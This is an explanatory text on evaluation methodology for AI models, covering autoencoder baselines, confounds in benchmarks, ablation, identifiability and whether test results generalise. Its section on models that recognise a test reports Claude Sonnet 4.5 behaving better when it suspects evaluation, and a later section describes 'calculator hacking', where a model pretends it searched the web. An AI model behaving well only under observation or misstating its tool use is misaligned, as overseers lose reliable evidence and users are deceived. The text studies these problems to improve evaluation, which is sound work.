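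According to the abstract, the baselines nearly matched the trained versions, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. These figures do not all come from the same baseline. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
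| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Of the three restricted versions, the frozen decoder did best at probing but worst at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder came second at probing and first at editing. Choosing the best baseline separately for each measure gives the baselines more chances to score well than the trained autoencoder had.

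The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any starting direction is less than 10⁻³⁰⁰. This rules out only an exact match, so the decoder can still move a long way towards a real feature.

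They partly addressed this by tightening the limit to a required similarity of 0.95. A direction's similarity to any direction at right angles to its start can then be at most 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Most of the soft-frozen version's success on these two measures therefore does not depend on the extra movement that the looser limit allowed.

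In both versions with a restricted decoder, the encoder was free to learn. This matters most for interpretability, which depends on when a feature is active and hardly at all on the direction it adds. The high score of 0.87 came from an autoencoder that could learn when to activate its features. The baseline with a frozen encoder could not learn this, and it did much worse than the trained version, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

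Correcting for chance also makes the results look less close. Guessing scores 0.5 on the probing test, so 0.72 and 0.69 become 0.44 and 0.38. The frozen decoder keeps about 86% of the trained version's advantage over guessing, which is still striking for random directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by luck.

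The causal editing score averages the success of the intended change and the preservation of everything else, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. In layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including the trained ones. One frozen version explained none of the variance and scored exactly at chance on probing, but still scored 0.485 on causal editing. The test barely worked at these two layers, so the similar scores there don't show that random features are as good as trained ones. Only layer 12 of Gemma provides a useful comparison.

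The statistical evidence is limited too. The interpretability scores and most comparisons across different numbers of active features used one seed. With three seeds, the trained autoencoders were significantly better than frozen versions in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing, and 20 of 30 on editing. Chance alone would produce about three significant results among the 60 probing and editing comparisons, so training clearly helps. But these comparisons include the weakest baselines, and the strongest baselines were often too close to the trained version to distinguish with three seeds.

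A good score on these measures does not establish that an autoencoder has found the model's own features, because versions that could not have found them exactly often score nearly as well. The experiments do not show that trained autoencoders are no better than random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their work as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They noticed that explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of the training steps, close to its final value of 0.86, while most directions were still near their random starting points. If many directions stay near where they began, this could also help explain why autoencoders with different seeds learn different features.

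For new autoencoder designs, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three restricted versions on the same data, with several seeds where possible, and reporting the gap separately for each measure. These comparisons test how much the learned dictionary adds. A complementary baseline keeps the autoencoder intact and randomises the language model, to test whether the features reflect anything that the model learned. They cite a 2025 study by Thomas Heap and colleagues that did this and still found features that looked interpretable.

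## Confound control: ruling out other causes of the result

A model can beat every baseline for reasons other than the ability being tested. For example, one that has memorised the olympiad answers will score far above guessing, and we can't tell from the score alone how it did so. Memorisation is then a *confound*, meaning something that affects the outcome of a comparison and also differs between the things being compared.

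Suppose a company's programmers send coding tasks to two models and give model A most of the hard ones. A solves 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, while B solves 80% and 40%. If A gets 20 easy and 80 hard tasks, it solves 58 out of 100. B gets 80 easy and 20 hard tasks and solves 72. B looks 14 points better overall, although A is 10 points better on both kinds of task. Difficulty is the confound because it affects both which model gets a task and whether the model solves it.

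Statisticians describe this using *potential outcomes*. Each task has one outcome if A attempts it and another if B does, and the company sees only one of the two. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, gives the usual condition for a fair comparison, called *unconfoundedness*. The potential outcomes must be independent of whether A or B gets the task, once the recorded factors are held constant. This holds here within each level of difficulty but not overall.

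*Matching* compares hard tasks only with hard tasks and easy tasks only with easy ones. It controls only for factors that somebody recorded. *Randomisation* assigns each task by something like a coin toss, so unrecorded factors also balance out, apart from chance differences. But it cannot separate the effects of things that always occur together. If one AI system always runs with a better code editor, a randomised trial shows only that the system and editor together are better, so the researcher also has to *hold conditions* such as the editor *fixed*.

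*Blinding* keeps people who could influence a result from knowing which condition they are in or what the right answer is. A *negative control* is a case where the supposed cause cannot operate. If the effect appears there, something else is producing it.

### The horse that read its questioner

In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed the horse could calculate, and a commission of experts found no trickery. In *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst reports the experiments that explained the performance.

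Pfungst showed the horse Hans cards with numbers on them. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present could see the card, and in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number. Pfungst alternated the two conditions, so tiredness or a bad mood could not account for the difference. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the answer.

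Hans evidently needed someone who knew the answer, but these trials did not show why. Pfungst next fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered 6% of 35 questions correctly when he could not see the questioner and 89% of 56 when he could. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort from them did not cause the difference.

An earlier attempt with smaller blinders shows how an incomplete control can mislead. In 39 of 108 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had peeked. He was right in 72% of those, compared with 24% of the 25 trials in which he certainly saw nothing. Anyone who counted the doubtful trials as unseen, as von Osten did, would have calculated a success rate of about 53% and concluded that Hans didn't need to see.

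The cue was a tiny upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without noticing when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst reports that he could make Hans fail by suppressing the movement and make him stop at any number by producing it on purpose. This is stronger evidence than the test with blinders alone, because he both removed the suspected cause and introduced it.

A control rules out only the causes it removes, and even Pfungst's precautions had gaps. Hans got 4 of 14 calendar questions right when nobody present was supposed to know the answers, but his keeper was standing nearby and happened to know those four dates.

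### Answers that the options give away

Multiple-choice questions can contain similar cues. Their writers may make the right option longer, more carefully worded or different in type from the others. A *partial-input test* checks for such cues by removing the question and leaving only the options.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options for 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All the models scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science, where guessing would score about 25%. One question asked what would best demonstrate a heat-releasing reaction and offered a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. After the researchers replaced the engine with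 a gas stove, the model no longer chose the correct answer from the options alone.

Another way to find such cues is to train a model on the answer options alone, without the questions. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) did this with the small model Qwen3-4B, which then did well on held-out items. A much smaller model, with about 500 million parameters, reached similar accuracy on MMLU and two other benchmarks. The options must therefore contain patterns that recur across a whole benchmark.

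The effect on an ordinary score is less clear, because a model that can answer without the question may still use it when it is there. Success from the options alone also doesn't always depend on a trivial cue. Balepur and colleagues read 180 written reasoning traces from ARC and found that models also recalled facts, eliminated false statements and tried to reconstruct the missing question. When models tried to reconstruct the question, their version matched the real one 83% of the time if they answered correctly, compared with 9% if they answered wrongly. Such reasoning requires some of the knowledge that the test was meant to measure. However, the traces may not faithfully show how the models chose, and the researchers could not rule out that the models had seen the questions in training.

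Deleting every question that a model can answer from the options alone would therefore be a crude remedy. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed questions, has three models answer without seeing the question and takes a majority vote. When models saw the full question, they were much more accurate on the questions they could answer this way, but slightly less accurate on questions flagged for actual shortcuts than on the rest. Deleting every question that models can answer from the options might mainly remove easy questions.

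Evaluators can remove multiple-choice options by asking models to write their own answers, then checking those against a reference answer. This can also change how the models rank. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 32B dropped markedly. But the test now needs a grader, which has biases of its own.

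### Questions seen in training

Many benchmarks are on the web with their answers, and language models learn from web text. A model can therefore recall an answer it could not have worked out, a problem researchers call *contamination*. The direct check is to search the training data for the test questions, but usually only the developer can do this, and a simple search misses paraphrases and translations.

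Outsiders can write new questions that match the old ones. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 school mathematics problems to resemble those in GSM8K, a widely used benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models at the time dropped little or not at all. The comparison depends on the two sets being equally hard, so the researchers matched them on features such as the number of steps and how often people solved them.

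*The SWE-Bench Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shanchao Liang and colleagues, used a partial-input test. In SWE-bench, a model has to repair real software, given a description of the fault and access to the code. Liang and colleagues withheld the code and asked models which file contained the fault. Models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks, but at most 53% of the time for tasks from other projects. Memorisation of the tasks could explain this gap, but so could general familiarity with the projects, which are popular and have file layouts that appear all over the web. Few people would call such familiarity cheating, since a programmer who knows a project well has the same advantage.

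In 2023, Yonatan Oren and colleagues proposed a test for whether a model was trained on a benchmark file, and it needs no new questions. If the benchmark's questions could just as well have come in any order, a model that wasn't trained on the file should have no tendency to assign the published order a higher probability. A researcher shuffles the questions 99 times and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to each version. If the published order has a higher probability than all 99 shuffled versions, the p-value is 1/100. This is strong evidence that the model was trained on the file, because the shuffling was random and no difference in difficulty can explain the result. But the test needs access to the model's probabilities, and it can miss a model trained only on paraphrases or scattered questions. It also doesn't measure how much the exposure raised the model's score.

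### Unequal prompts, tools and effort

Two models may get different scores because researchers tested them differently. When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it compared the model's 90.0% on MMLU with 86.4% for GPT-4. Gemini's score came from a procedure that sampled 32 chains of reasoning for each question, while GPT-4's came from a prompt with five worked examples. Google's technical report also gave both models' scores under each procedure, and the ranking depended on which one was used. GPT-4 led 86.4% to 83.7% with five examples, and Gemini led 90.0% to 87.3% with 32 chains.

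Access to tools can matter even more. In July 2025, xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents at once, scored 44.4% with tools. Grok 4 Heavy had both tools and extra agents, so we can't tell from these two scores alone how much each contributed.

To isolate the effect of step-by-step reasoning, Balepur and colleagues gave the same models the same questions with and without it. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models saw the full question, and in 15 when they saw only the answer options. On SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, GPT-5 Mini and two other models scored about the same with and without the question when they answered immediately. When they reasoned first, seeing the question helped noticeably more. A benchmark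 can therefore look badly confounded when models answer immediately but much less so when they reason first.

Evaluators can control for differences in prompting by giving every model the same prompt, but this isn't neutral if somebody developed that prompt on one of the models. Alternatively, they can spend the same amount of time and money looking for each model's best prompt. This measures what a model can do with careful prompting, whereas a fixed prompt measures what an ordinary user might get. With either method, a low score may only mean that nobody found the right prompt, so it is safer to read capability scores as lower limits.

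### Graders that prefer length and style

Model graders tend to prefer longer answers. In AlpacaEval, a grader compares a model's answers with a reference model's, and the score is how often the tested model wins. In 2024 Yann Dubois and colleagues tested the reference model, a version of GPT-4, against itself, which should give a win rate of 50%. The rate fell to 22.9% when they told the tested copy to be concise, and rose to 64.3% when they told it to be verbose.

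Their correction fits a regression to the grader's choices:

log-odds of winning = effect of the model + effect of the length difference + effect of the question

It then sets the length difference to zero and recalculates the win rate. After this correction, the concise version had a win rate of 41.9% and the verbose version 51.6%, so the gap between them shrank from 41 points to about 10.

The correction assumes that length is a confound, but a longer answer may win because it includes something useful that the shorter one left out. In that case length is partly a mediator, a step on the way from quality to the grader's verdict, and adjusting for it removes some of the effect of quality. The regression cannot distinguish these cases. A cleaner test is to pad an answer without adding content and check whether its mark goes up. Comparing graders will not expose the bias if they all share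 it, as Kishore's simulation showed.

People have similar stylistic preferences. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place on Chatbot Arena. The public version later entered at around 32nd. Style probably explains part of the gap, though the two versions may have differed in other ways.

### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is supposed to show how a model will behave in use. If the model can tell tests from real use and behaves better in tests, the score measures only its behaviour under observation.

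In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues tested whether models can tell tests from real use. They used 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds, drawn from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, meaning it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92.

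A model's recognition that it is being tested is a confound only if it changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic investigated this in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), which describes the model's safety testing. In about 13% of transcripts from one automated audit, the model said it might be in a test, and it generally behaved unusually well afterwards. This correlation does not establish that recognition improved behaviour, because the most artificial scenarios may also be the ones where behaving well is easiest. Anthropic therefore suppressed internal representations related to recognising a test. Misbehaviour increased in some cases but remained less common than in the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.

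The most serious behaviour, such as active deception, clearly increased only when the suppressed representations were also plausibly related to deception or misalignment, so in those cases the intervention may have changed more than the model's awareness of the test. The 13% figure counts only what the model wrote down, so a lower figure for a later model could mean that it recognised tests less often or just that it mentioned them less often. More realistic tests help, but transcripts alone cannot show that a model believed a test was real.

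### What an ablation breaks

Interpretability researchers have an easier job than Pfungst in one respect, because they can run a model twice on the same input and change a single component in the second run. They then see both potential outcomes, and the input cannot be a confound, but it remains uncertain what the change did.

Suppose a component outputs 9 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 11 when it is plural, and later layers have learned to work with values near 10. *Zero ablation* sets the output to 0, which those layers have never received, so the model may fail at many tasks unrelated to grammar. *Mean ablation* sets it to 10, which removes the distinction and stays close to the normal range. *Resampled ablation* copies the value from another sentence, so it is always a real 9 or 11. But if one sentence's subject is singular and the other's is plural, the model receives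 false information, and a drop in performance reflects both the loss of the right information and the harm done by the wrong information.

| Ablation | Replacement value | What the model loses | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The information and the component's usual contribution | The value may be far outside the normal range and disrupt unrelated work |
| Mean | The average over a set of reference texts | Whatever varies among those texts | The average may be a value that never occurs |
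| Resampled | The value from another input | The link between the component and the current input | The value carries information about the other input and may clash with the rest of the run |

A drop in performance after zero ablation doesn't show what the component did, or even that it had anything to do with the task. In 2024, Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed replacing the component's output with the constant that harms the model least. In their experiments, the usual methods did considerably more damage than this constant. The extra damage cannot come from losing the component's information, because the constant removes that too.

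Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* replaces activations with ones from other samples instead of adding random noise, partly because noise takes the model outside its normal range. Noise may also have no effect if the activation is much larger than the noise.

Mean and resampled ablation also depend on the reference texts. If these are all sentences about two people, ablation changes the details but preserves the component's information that there are two people. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) tested different contrasting examples on the task of completing a sentence with a later year. Circuit identification worked well with examples that closely resembled the task but switched off the behaviour, and considerably worse with unrelated sentences.

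If performance doesn't drop when a component is removed, the result is ambiguous too, because other components may take over, which researchers call the *hydra effect*. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that discovery algorithms handle these backup components poorly, along with negative components, which actively reduce performance on the task. An algorithm that selects components that improve performance will leave out the negative ones, even though they are part of how the model produces its answer.

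Even when confounds have been ruled out, an effect supports only a limited claim. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* distinguishes a component's identity from its role. Ablation can show that an attention head belongs to a circuit. To claim that the head copies names, a researcher also needs evidence that its weights fit that function and that it does not do the same thing on other inputs.

### Unit tests for circuits and features

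*When Circuits Are Too Broad* (ICML 2026) proposes checks for claims about circuits and features, similar to the unit tests programmers use to check that a small piece of code does what it should. The proposal starts from the premise that an intervention can change the target behaviour simply because it is broad, or because it responds to particular words.

Suppose a researcher claims that a feature represents negative sentiment, because suppressing it makes the model call bad reviews good. The protocol has four checks:

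- *Nuisance rewrites* change the wording but not the sentiment, for example from "The film was dreadful" to "I found this movie dreadful". The effect should remain.
- *Matched negatives* keep the wording similar but change the sentiment, as in "The film was far from dreadful". The effect should disappear.
- *Off-target damage* is what the intervention does to unrelated abilities, such as grammar or recalling facts. It should be small.
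- *Cheap baselines* get the same budget, for instance the same number of features, chosen by a simple search for negative words. The proposed feature should do better.

Almost any intervention will change the target behaviour if it is strong enough. The paper therefore plots the target effect against off-target damage over a range of strengths, and calls the result a *specificity frontier*. In a hypothetical example, two interventions both flip 60% of the verdicts on bad reviews, but one damages 5% of unrelated answers and the other 40%. Reporting only the target effect would make them look equally good.

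The evidence so far comes from a controlled case study and a small pilot on distilgpt2, a compact older model. In both, looking only at the target effect hid failures with particular words and with negation. This suggests the checks can catch bad claims, but the pilot is too small to show how many published circuits would fail them.

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) shows the value of a control that can count against the hypothesis. The study grouped heads that tend to be active together, then compared the effect of ablating a group with that of ablating random heads. In the model OLMoE, the effect for one candidate group differed from that for random heads by more than five standard deviations, but in the wrong direction. The group would have passed a test that checked only whether the difference was significant.

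*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) sets different standards for positive and negative results about models' explanations of their own answers. A positive result must beat a control that changes the activations by a comparable amount, and the intervention must also have changed the variable that the claim names. A negative result supports only the conclusion "not established", because the information might travel through another part of the model or in a form that the method cannot detect.

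### When several explanations fit

Even if an explanation passes all these checks, another, incompatible explanation might pass them too. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the available data could in principle single out one value for it, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the idea to explanations of neural networks. When an explanation is not identifiable, collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because the rival explanations predict the same data.

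The paper identifies two sources of this problem. The first, *underspecification*, mainly affects methods that predict something from activations, such as probes. With 1,000 texts and 2,304 activation values for each, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, and in infinitely many ways. The remedy is to restrict which explanations are acceptable, for example by penalising large weights. This selects one probe, but the preference for small weights is an assumption rather than something learned from the data.

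*Overdetermination* mainly affects interventions. It occurs when several pathways in the network are each sufficient for the behaviour. In the paper's smallest example, an input X is 0 or 1, two nodes A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Ablating B by setting it to 0 leaves the output correct, so A alone looks like the circuit. Ablating A instead makes B alone look like the circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't resolve this, because A and B are interchangeable.

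A different intervention shows which explanation is correct. If the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but an explanation that includes only B predicts 0. The same test on B rules out the explanation that includes only A, which leaves the circuit with both nodes. Here the researcher knew which intervention would distinguish the explanations. In a large network, a pathway may be active only in some contexts, and finding the right interventions is an open problem.

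More extreme interventions are not necessarily more informative. *poking and editing the circuits* describes a toy network in which pushing a node far outside its usual range made most of the candidate subcircuits match the full model's output. This is probably because the network's units level off at extreme values, so the candidates all give the same output.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler steps compute XOR. For example, one can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

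The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logical steps. On average, a circuit had about 536 interpretations consistent with its activations, for a total of more than 45,000. Next, they started with two algorithms and searched for places in the network where each would fit. They found 159 places, including at least one for each algorithm, where every swap of activations had exactly the effect expected from the algorithm.

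As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These totals exaggerate the variety somewhat, since two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. The networks are also tiny and designed very differently from a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might fade in larger models but argue that someone would have to show this. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. They also point out that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the aim is only to predict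 or control what the network does, because several explanations can do this equally well. A claim to have found *the* algorithm that a model uses does require a unique explanation.

### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

An intervention supports a causal claim only if certain assumptions hold. Lin and Liu list three for patching. The chosen components must account for all the causal pathways, the patch must not activate a pathway that is normally dormant, and the measured output must reflect the behaviour being studied. A large patching effect does not show that the second assumption holds, because the effect could come from a dormant pathway that the patch activated.

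Economists are used to stating the assumptions behind their causal claims. Lin and Liu examined ten papers to see whether interpretability researchers do the same. None had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. None tested whether its assumptions could be false, though three included a partial check. Five presented a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the measure from the assumptions, and another three did so in part.

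The authors chose these ten papers deliberately and a single coder judged them, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is. In a second audit, two coders covered 30 papers and also found no section on assumptions, but they read only the abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, which would rarely reveal such a section. Agreement between the coders was also low, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. The number of papers that substituted a measure for an assumption was 19 or 26, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. The full-text reading of ten papers is better evidence, despite the smaller sample.

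An assumption can be untestable even when it is stated. Nobody can list every dormant pathway in a large model, or every way a benchmark question might have reached the training data. Controls rule out particular alternative explanations, but the conclusion still depends on there being no others that matter. Lin and Liu therefore ask authors to say, for each main assumption, what evidence would count against it and how the conclusion would change if it were false.

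## Generalisation: whether a result holds beyond the test

Even a score free of confounds describes only the problems, conditions and model in the test. A researcher whose model scores 75% on twenty olympiad problems usually wants to know more, such as whether the model could help a mathematician with research. Drawing that conclusion from the score takes up to four steps, each of which depends on its own assumption.

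| What changes | Olympiad example | Assumption | Test that could refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Twenty new problems of the same kind | Old and new problems are fair samples from one population | Write new problems to the same specification and compare the scores |
| Conditions | The same kind of problem, posed by a pupil in a rambling message | The ability works equally well under the new conditions | Change one condition at a time and test again |
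| Models | The next version, or another company's model | The new model resembles the old one in whatever produced the result | Repeat the procedure on the new model without retuning it |
| Outcome | Useful help with research | Whatever raises the score also raises the outcome, and nothing else holds the outcome back | Measure the outcome itself |

In machine learning, "generalisation" usually means prediction on *held-out data*. Researchers set aside a random part of a dataset, train on the rest and then test on the part they set aside. This checks only whether a result holds for new items from the same dataset, because a random split gives both parts the same sources, format and quirks. Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps that passed such a test but failed when the sentences contained new names.

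*External validity* is whether a result holds for the same outcome under new conditions, with new models or, in trials with people, with new participants. An example is whether a tool that speeds up programmers at one company also speeds them up at another. *Predictive validity* is whether a test score predicts a different outcome. Psychologists usually measure it as the correlation between the score and something they record separately, for example between admission scores and grades a year later. A test can have one without the other, since an exam might give consistent results in every school and still be useless for predicting how pupils do at work.

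The strength of a predictive correlation also depends on how much test-takers' scores vary. If a university admits only the top tenth of applicants, admission scores will correlate weakly with grades among its students, even if the scores would have predicted grades well among all applicants.

### Novices in a laboratory

By 2025 language models were beating experts on written tests of laboratory biology. On the Virology Capabilities Test, introduced that year by Jasper Götting and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Such scores raised concern that a model could guide a beginner through making a virus. That inference extends the result to different conditions, because a beginner is asking the questions, and to a different outcome, because the work is physical.

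In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with biology tasks in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They chose the models, which included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, for their scores on the virology test and other biology benchmarks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

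Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a large effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. In both cases, models would roughly double the success rate, which the interval does not exclude.

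The other results suggest a modest benefit. Among participants with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that models raise success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, but they designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Participants with models also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the comparisons are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

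The low success rate is the clearer finding. Almost 95% of the people who had help from models that outscored experts on written questions still failed to complete the core tasks, so the models' high scores did not mean that beginners using them could do the work of experts. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. The models also often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. The trial can't separate these causes. Doing so would have required, for instance, a third group of trained biologists using the same models.

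The trial also did not measure predictive validity in the strict sense. Everyone in the model group had access to the same top-scoring models, so the trial cannot show whether a model with a higher benchmark score helps beginners more. Newer models have since replaced all of them, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Programmers on their own projects

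Software has a similar contrast between tests and work. In earlier experiments with set exercises, AI tools had made programmers 21% and 56% faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial for METR on real work instead. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from large open-source projects on which they had worked for five years on average. A simulated coin toss then decided, task by task, whether they could use AI. The measured effect was

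change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Listing the tasks before the coin toss fixes the outcome being measured, whereas a count of finished tasks can rise just because people split their work into smaller pieces.

The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would save 39% and 38% of the time. The developers had expected to save 24%, and afterwards they still believed that they had saved 20%, which is evidence against using people's own impressions to measure speed. Becker and colleagues do not claim that the slowdown applies to other programmers or later models. The developers knew their code unusually well, the projects had strict standards, and the main models were Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations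 old.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In its February 2026 update, METR estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers both estimates unreliable.

The problem arose because developers increasingly wanted to use AI tools. Some refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. When developers held back tasks before the coin toss that decided whether they could use AI, the comparison stayed fair but the set of tasks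 became unrepresentative, which harmed external validity. Some developers also left tasks unfinished after the toss had ruled out AI, which damaged the comparison itself. METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger than its estimates.

A newer design gives up some realism to avoid this problem. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 for eight hours. Everyone had the same task of making a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. All participants had AI help, and none could choose an easier task. Comparing two models also gives the kind of evidence that the biology trial lacked. But a single task doesn't show whether the result holds on other tasks, and the speed-up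 is relative to using Opus 4.6, not to working without AI.

Faster coding can have little effect on what a company produces. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but software output did not rise in proportion. With AI agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so review became the bottleneck. The assumption that nothing else limits output failed here, and a better coding benchmark would not have revealed that.

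Similarly, a capability index shows which model is strongest, but not whether that model is good enough for a particular job. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two at the top of its capability index.

### A test that predicted deployment

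Some tests do predict what happens later. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Model graders then checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned content or deceiving the user about tools, and the rate they found was the forecast. After release, the same graders measured the rate in real conversations.

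The researchers froze their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the procedure after the model's release. They checked earlier releases in retrospect. The usual alternative to simulation is a set of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Among comparable cases where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13, while those prompts did so in 7 of 13, which is close to chance.

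Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This makes the method look better than it is, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and repeating the previous model's rates would probably also produce a high correlation. When Williams and colleagues compared the GPT-5.4 forecasts with this "no change" baseline, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but not on average. Its advantage was in anticipating change, since it beat the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold but in only 3 of the 9 that were more stable.

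The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer again in its own real conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the original rate had to come from the test environment, which accounted for most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

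The method works fairly well because the conversations are a random sample of real ones, the conditions are close to real use, and the outcome is the same quantity that the test measured. The test also gave the models few cues that could change their behaviour. A detector classified at least 98.9% of traditional test transcripts as tests but only 5.4% of real conversations, and its rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of its rate for real ones. However, the same graders produced both the forecast and the outcome, so any misbehaviour they overlook is missing from both. The study of ChatGPT also excluded business customers and conversations with attached files.

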